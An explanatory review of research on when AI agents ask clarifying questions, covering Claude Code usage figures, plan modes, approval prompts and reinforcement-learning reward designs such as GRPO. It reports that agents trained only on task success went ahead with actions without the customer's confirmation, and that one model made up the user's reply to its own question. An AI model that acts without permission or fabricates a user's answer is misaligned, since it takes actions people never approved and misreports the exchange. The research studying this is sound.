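| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
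| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

If this mix also holds for the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to clarify a vague request in about 2% of turns. The figure rises to about 8% if it includes turns where Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches, since Claude is also asking what the user wants there. These estimates are rough, but they show how much the headline figure depends on what counts as clarification.

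The most common reason people interrupted Claude, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, which suggests that Claude also failed to ask some useful questions. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. It also says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so Claude's questions may result partly from training, not only from the product's design.

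### Planning modes and approval prompts

Some products give users a chance to correct misunderstandings. According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess*, OpenAI's Codex has a planning mode in which the agent gathers context, identifies ambiguities and proposes a plan before it writes any code. Claude Code has a similar Plan Mode. Its entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, compares the agent in this mode to a simple chatbot, whereas with automatic approval it can take many steps on its own. A plan can reveal a wrong assumption even if the agent asks no questions, but only if the user reads it carefully.

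Anthropic acknowledges that Plan Mode may have affected its clarification figures. It doesn't report separate rates for sessions with and without the feature, so the size of any effect is unknown.

Approval prompts are a weaker safeguard against misunderstandings. The user decides whether the agent may run a command or edit a file, and can approve a reasonable-looking command without realizing that the agent has misread the task. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of these prompts. Users also turn the prompts off more often as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%.

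Users can also give an agent standing instructions, such as a rule to ask whenever a task does not state what counts as success. The experiments suggest that the wording has to suit the model. Permission to ask had no effect on Qwen 3 Coder, which had to be told that asking was required, while strong encouragement led Llama 3.1 to ask about nearly every complete issue. Coding agents tend to guess, as chat models do, but the same model can ask almost never or almost always depending on its instructions.

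## How reinforcement learning on agent tasks affects asking

Developers often train agents with reinforcement learning on task success, in which the agent attempts a task and a program checks the result. No rater compares a question with an answer at this stage, so this training could teach an agent to guess even if raters had no bias against questions.

There is little evidence that reinforcement learning on agent tasks changes how often models ask clarifying questions. In one study, rewarding a model only for correct answers raised its rate of asking on ambiguous questions from 0% to 8.7%. In another, an agent trained on task success became much more likely to act without the user's confirmation. No published study seems to have counted a tool-using agent's clarifying questions before and after ordinary training of this kind.

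### Rewarding the result

A coding agent's reward usually depends on whether the finished code passes a set of tests. For an agent that changes orders or makes bookings, a program can compare the final database with the correct one. Neither check covers the conversation, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing detail gets the same reward as one that asks for it.

A common method for training on such rewards is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the others:

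advantage = (R − mean) / standard deviation

R is the reward for one attempt, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all attempts at that task. Training makes everything the agent wrote in that attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose an agent attempts an underspecified task eight times with no user available. Five attempts guess the missing detail correctly and pass the tests, two guess wrongly and fail, and one asks what the user wants, gets no reply, and also fails. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. After normalization, the attempt that asked gets (0 − 0.625) / 0.48, or about −1.29, the same as a wrong guess.

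If a user replies and the agent then passes the tests, six of the eight attempts succeed and the mean rises to 0.75:

| Attempts | Advantage if nobody replies | Advantage if a user replies |
|---|---|---|
| Five correct guesses | +0.77 | +0.58 |
| Two wrong guesses | −1.29 | −1.73 |
| One question | −1.29 | +0.58 |

When a user is there to answer, asking scores as well as a correct guess and better than the average guess, which scores −0.08. Training on the same task with the same tests now makes the model more likely to ask.

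This reward still gives the agent no reason to avoid needless questions. If the agent would have succeeded anyway, asking first earns the same reward unless the developers penalize questions. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) penalizes them in a shopping game where a customer might ask about "that jacket" in a room full of jackets. The model can name an item or ask about a feature such as its brand, and a scripted customer answers truthfully. Naming the right item earns 1, naming the wrong one loses 1, and each question subtracts 0.1. If one question would identify the item, asking it first earns 0.9, while a guess with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average. Asking therefore earns more whenever p is below 95%.

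Even a well-designed reward doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn to ask when it should. Khebour and Krishnaswamy found that GRPO chose the best number of questions less consistently than their own method, which leaves the language model fixed and trains a separate component to decide between asking and answering. One limitation of GRPO is that it can reinforce only what the agent tries. If an agent asks in 1% of its attempts, a group of eight attempts contains no question about 92% of the time, and training on that group cannot favor asking.

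### Training on correct answers alone

Li, Wu and Meng (2026) ran the most direct test in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions about tables in financial reports. Some questions left out a detail, such as which year they were about when the table listed figures for both 2018 and 2019. The model could ask GPT-4o, which simulated a user who knew what the question meant.

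One version of the model earned a reward only for its final answer. Others also earned a reward for questions whose replies made the correct answer more probable according to a frozen copy of the model. A further reward added 0.3 when the model asked for clarification of an ambiguous question, and subtracted 0.3 when it failed to do so or asked for clarification of a clear one.

| Training | Asking rate, ambiguous questions | Asking rate, clear questions | Answer score (F1) |
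|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0% | 0% | 58.1 |
| Reward for the answer | 8.7% | 3.5% | 68.3 |
| Answer and informative questions | 17.1% | 3.6% | 73.6 |
| Answer and timing | 76.3% | 16.7% | 74.4 |
| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 79.5 |

The model asked no questions before training, so rewarding the answer alone could not have lowered the rate. The rate rose only slightly, which fits the point about GRPO, since a model that rarely asks has few chances to learn that asking raises its reward. The experiment does not show how the same training would affect a model that already asks often.

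The large increase came from the timing reward, which relies on labels showing which questions are ambiguous. Ordinary agent training has no such labels. Even with all three rewards, the model probably asked for clarification on more clear questions than ambiguous ones, because only about 16% of the questions in the dataset are ambiguous. Removing the timing reward also made the model's clarifying questions worse. The model more often wrote a question and then made up the user's reply, or restated the request without asking anything. Li and colleagues trained each version once, and their task, looking up a figure in a table, is much shorter than repairing software.

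Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used longer tasks in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*. They trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, to find the functions that a software fix would have to change. They gave the agent issue descriptions cut from an average of 194 words to 11, and let it question a simulated user who had the full text. In one version, which was rewarded only for task success, the score for finding the right functions rose from 38.6 to 56.8, while the "proactivity" score barely changed, from 43.7 to 42.5.

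The proactivity score measures the share of sessions that demanded little effort from the user, not how often the agent asks questions. An agent loses credit for asking hard questions and for giving a wrong solution without asking, so the asking rate could rise or fall while the score stays flat.

In a preliminary experiment, Sun and colleagues removed all bonuses and penalties for questions. The agent then asked 4.65 questions per session, and they judged about half of these to be good. With the bonus and penalties in place, it asked 1.10, and 93% were good. The agent may still have earned rewards for following users' preferences, some of which called for several questions, so the experiment may not isolate the effect of training on task success. But the result is what we would expect from the GRPO calculation when a user always replies and questions carry no penalty.

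### Acting without the user's confirmation

An appendix to *Not Every User Says It All* contains the clearest sign that ordinary training can discourage checking with the user. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for an online shop. A language model played the customer, and the reward depended only on whether the final database was correct.

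To imitate users who communicate badly, the researchers replaced some sentences in the customer's replies with "[inaudible]" before they reached the agent. The simulated customer did not know that anything was missing. When the lost sentence was a "yes" to a proposed action, the agents responded very differently:

| Agent | Asked again | Went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74% | 18% |
| After training with customers whose replies arrived in full | At most 22% | 78% |

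Bao and colleagues blame the reward, which is based on a check of the database and not on whether the agent had permission. The customer in these tests had agreed, so going ahead gave the right result, but a real customer whose reply was lost might have said no. The trained agent had also never encountered a missing reply, and it may have learned to treat whatever follows a request for confirmation as approval.

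This comes closest to measuring one agent's asking before and after ordinary training on task success, but Bao and colleagues do not give the number of lost confirmations or a margin of error. Asking for permission also differs from asking a clarifying question, because an agent that asks for permission has already chosen an action. An agent could stop seeking approval and still ask for a missing order number.

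Nobody seems to have counted a coding agent's questions on the same incomplete tasks before and after training it to pass tests. Qwen 3 Coder asked no questions when they were optional, and reasoning-tuned models abstained less often. Both results are consistent with this kind of training reducing questions, but neither isolates its effect. Researchers could take a checkpoint that asks fairly often, train one copy with a user who replies and another with no user, and test both on complete and incomplete tasks. If only the copy trained without a user stopped asking, the missing replies would be the likely cause.

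### More questions without more success

Training with users who are hard to understand might teach an agent to ask clarifying questions. Bao and colleagues hid about 40% of the sentences in customers' replies during training. The table shows how often Qwen3.5-4B completed its tasks on τ²-bench and on ToolWOZ, a set of restaurant, hotel, train and attraction bookings.

| Training | τ²-bench, full replies | τ²-bench, 40% hidden | ToolWOZ, full replies | ToolWOZ, 40% hidden |
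|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| With full replies | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| With 40% hidden | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Training with incomplete replies did not make the agent better at handling them. On τ²-bench, it also appeared to lower the agent's score by about seven points with customers whose replies arrived in full.

A prompt made agents ask more but barely changed their success rate. On ToolWOZ, Bao and colleagues warned the agent that the customer's replies might be incomplete and told it to ask the customer to repeat them before making a booking. With this prompt, the agent asked five times as often after a reply with hidden text. When 40% of sentences were hidden, the success rate rose by 1.9 percentage points for the untrained agent and fell by 1.2 points for the agent trained with full replies, but both changes were within the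 noise.

The timing of a question seems to matter more than the number. The researchers took 150 unfinished ToolWOZ conversations in which hidden text appeared to contain a detail the task needed, and continued each one in several ways. Restoring the lost reply improved the average reward by 11.0 points. The other changes recovered only part of that:

| Change to the conversation | Share of the 11.0 points recovered |
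|---|---|
| Agent asks the customer to repeat once, at the point of the loss | 41% |
| Agent learns which booking details are missing | 14% |
| Agent asks whenever text is hidden | 12% |

The margins of error are wide, so the advantage of a single request could be smaller than it looks. A later audit found that many of the 150 conversations were mislabeled. In the 105 with correct labels, even a well-timed request recovered only 25% of the gain from restoring the reply.

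On τ²-bench, the agent often asked without prompting. Bao and colleagues traced order numbers, email addresses and other identifying details through 5,210 conversations from the training run with 40% of sentences hidden. When one of these details was lost, the agent asked in 76% of cases, and 94% of the lost details were recovered, mostly because the customer repeated them. Only 2.8% of conversations had a detail that was never recovered. Success in those was 28.9 points lower, which lowers the average across all conversations by less than one point. Hiding text lowered the success of the agent trained with full replies by 12.7 points, so unrecovered details explain little of that drop.

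The 76% figure comes from an agent in the middle of training, and there is no matching figure for the untrained model. An agent trained on task success can therefore ask often, but it is unclear whether the training raised or lowered the rate.

The researchers suspect that agents don't know which requirements are still open. When they asked the 4B agents to list the booking details a customer had not yet given, the agents listed 62–65% of the missing details but also 53–58% of the details they had already received. An agent that confuses the two will waste many of its questions on details it already has. Some of the labels in this test were wrong, so the figures are rough.

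Rewarding the agent for asking did not work either. Bao and colleagues added a bonus of 0.1 to the reward when the agent tried to repair a gap, for example by requesting missing information. The agent did this no more often than one trained without the bonus, and success did not improve. GRPO helps explain this because it compares each attempt at a task with the mean of its group, so a bonus that every attempt earns cancels out. The bonus gave a signal different from the task reward in only 6.6% of groups. More than a third of the bonuses went to routine questions after the customer's opening message.

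GRPO also gives every turn in an attempt the same credit, so a useful question gets no more than a repeated search that failed. The researchers' method instead compares turns from different attempts that had reached a similar situation. Starting from a copy of Qwen3.5-2B that had gone through a little SFT, and with 40% of sentences hidden, it completed 76.8% of ToolWOZ tasks. GRPO completed 62.5% from the same start and 72.0% from the original model. The new method's agent asked more questions than the GRPO agent with the same start, but needed fewer replies from the customer. The agent that asked more was also more successful in this comparison, though the better credit for each turn may have improved other decisions too.

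### Rewarding good questions

Several teams have rewarded the clarifying questions themselves. In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on booking conversations they had made ambiguous on purpose. A language model scored each clarifying question for qualities such as relevance and clarity, and the reward did not include task success. In simulated bookings, the success rate rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and the average conversation shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8.

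Good questions evidently helped the model complete these tasks, but Acikgoz and colleagues don't report how often it asked them. They acknowledge that their reward doesn't penalize needless questions. Part of the reward reaches its full value only when a reply contains a clarifying question, so a model that rightly asks nothing gets a lower reward.

DPO did almost as well, with a success rate of 45.7%. It was trained on pairs of conversations, one that included the necessary question and succeeded and one that left it out and failed. Like double-turn labels, these pairs base a question's value on what happens afterward.

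Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that asks the user questions before a separate coding agent starts work. They decided against rewarding it for solved issues because scoring each set of questions would have required a full run of the coding agent, and the result would not have shown which question helped. As a result, no version of CLARITI was trained on task success alone.

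Instead, CLARITI earned rewards for questions that the issue did not already answer, that were specific to the issue, that the user could answer, and that concerned the kinds of information most closely linked to success in earlier tests. Error messages and similar evidence of a failure ranked highest. The test used 250 incomplete issues and a simulated user who had the complete versions:

| Source of the questions | Questions per issue | Issues solved |
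|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.4% |
| CLARITI after SFT only | 1.5 | 24.2% |
| CLARITI without the reward for answerable questions | 2.5 | 24.4% |
| CLARITI without the reward for relevant information | 2.2 | 32.0% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |

The coding agent solved 41.6% of issues when given them in full. CLARITI nearly matched GPT-5's success rate, with a difference of three issues, while asking 41% fewer questions. Asking more did not reliably improve results. The version of CLARITI trained without the reward for answerable questions asked 2.5 questions per issue and did barely better than asking none.

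Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the coding agent's instructions, but their measurements only weakly support this. That version scored 0.34 for answerability, close to 0.37 for the full CLARITI. The SFT model scored slightly higher, at 0.38, but solved just as few issues. Some other difference between the questions probably mattered more.

Training can also aim to reduce the number of questions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), a reward for informative questions cut the use of a question-asking component from 4.2 to 1.3 times per task on an earlier version of τ²-bench. The asking rate alone doesn't show whether the remaining questions were better targeted.

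Sun and colleagues trained an agent with rewards for completing the task, asking questions the user could easily answer, and following the user's preferences. The share of sessions in which the agent asked at least one question rose from 50% to 100% on vague requests to find functions, and from 51% to 85% on vague research tasks. It stayed low on precise requests.

But the extra questions did little to improve task success. The agent scored 56.3 for finding functions, compared with 56.8 for the version trained on task success alone, and 26.6 on the research tasks, compared with 25.5. The main gain was in the proactivity score on the function task, which was 75.6 compared with 42.5. On complete repairs, the agent's success rate rose from 29% to about 36% for vague issues but fell from 56% to about 53% for precise ones.

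All of these results depend on simulated users who know the answer and usually give it. Which model simulates the user seems to matter little for task success. Sun and colleagues tested their agent with five simulators, and its score for finding functions stayed between 54.7 and 58.1. Real people could differ from all five, so the researchers also recruited 33 people with programming experience to work with the agents on software issues.

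The trained agent asked questions in 98% of these sessions, compared with 35% for the agents it was tested against. Participants thought the number of questions was about right 79% of the time, though some complained that the agent asked too many questions or that its questions were too general. They gave the agent an overall score of 3.75 and the original model 3.45. The agent resolved 71% of the problems, and the original model, which asked far fewer questions, resolved 70%.
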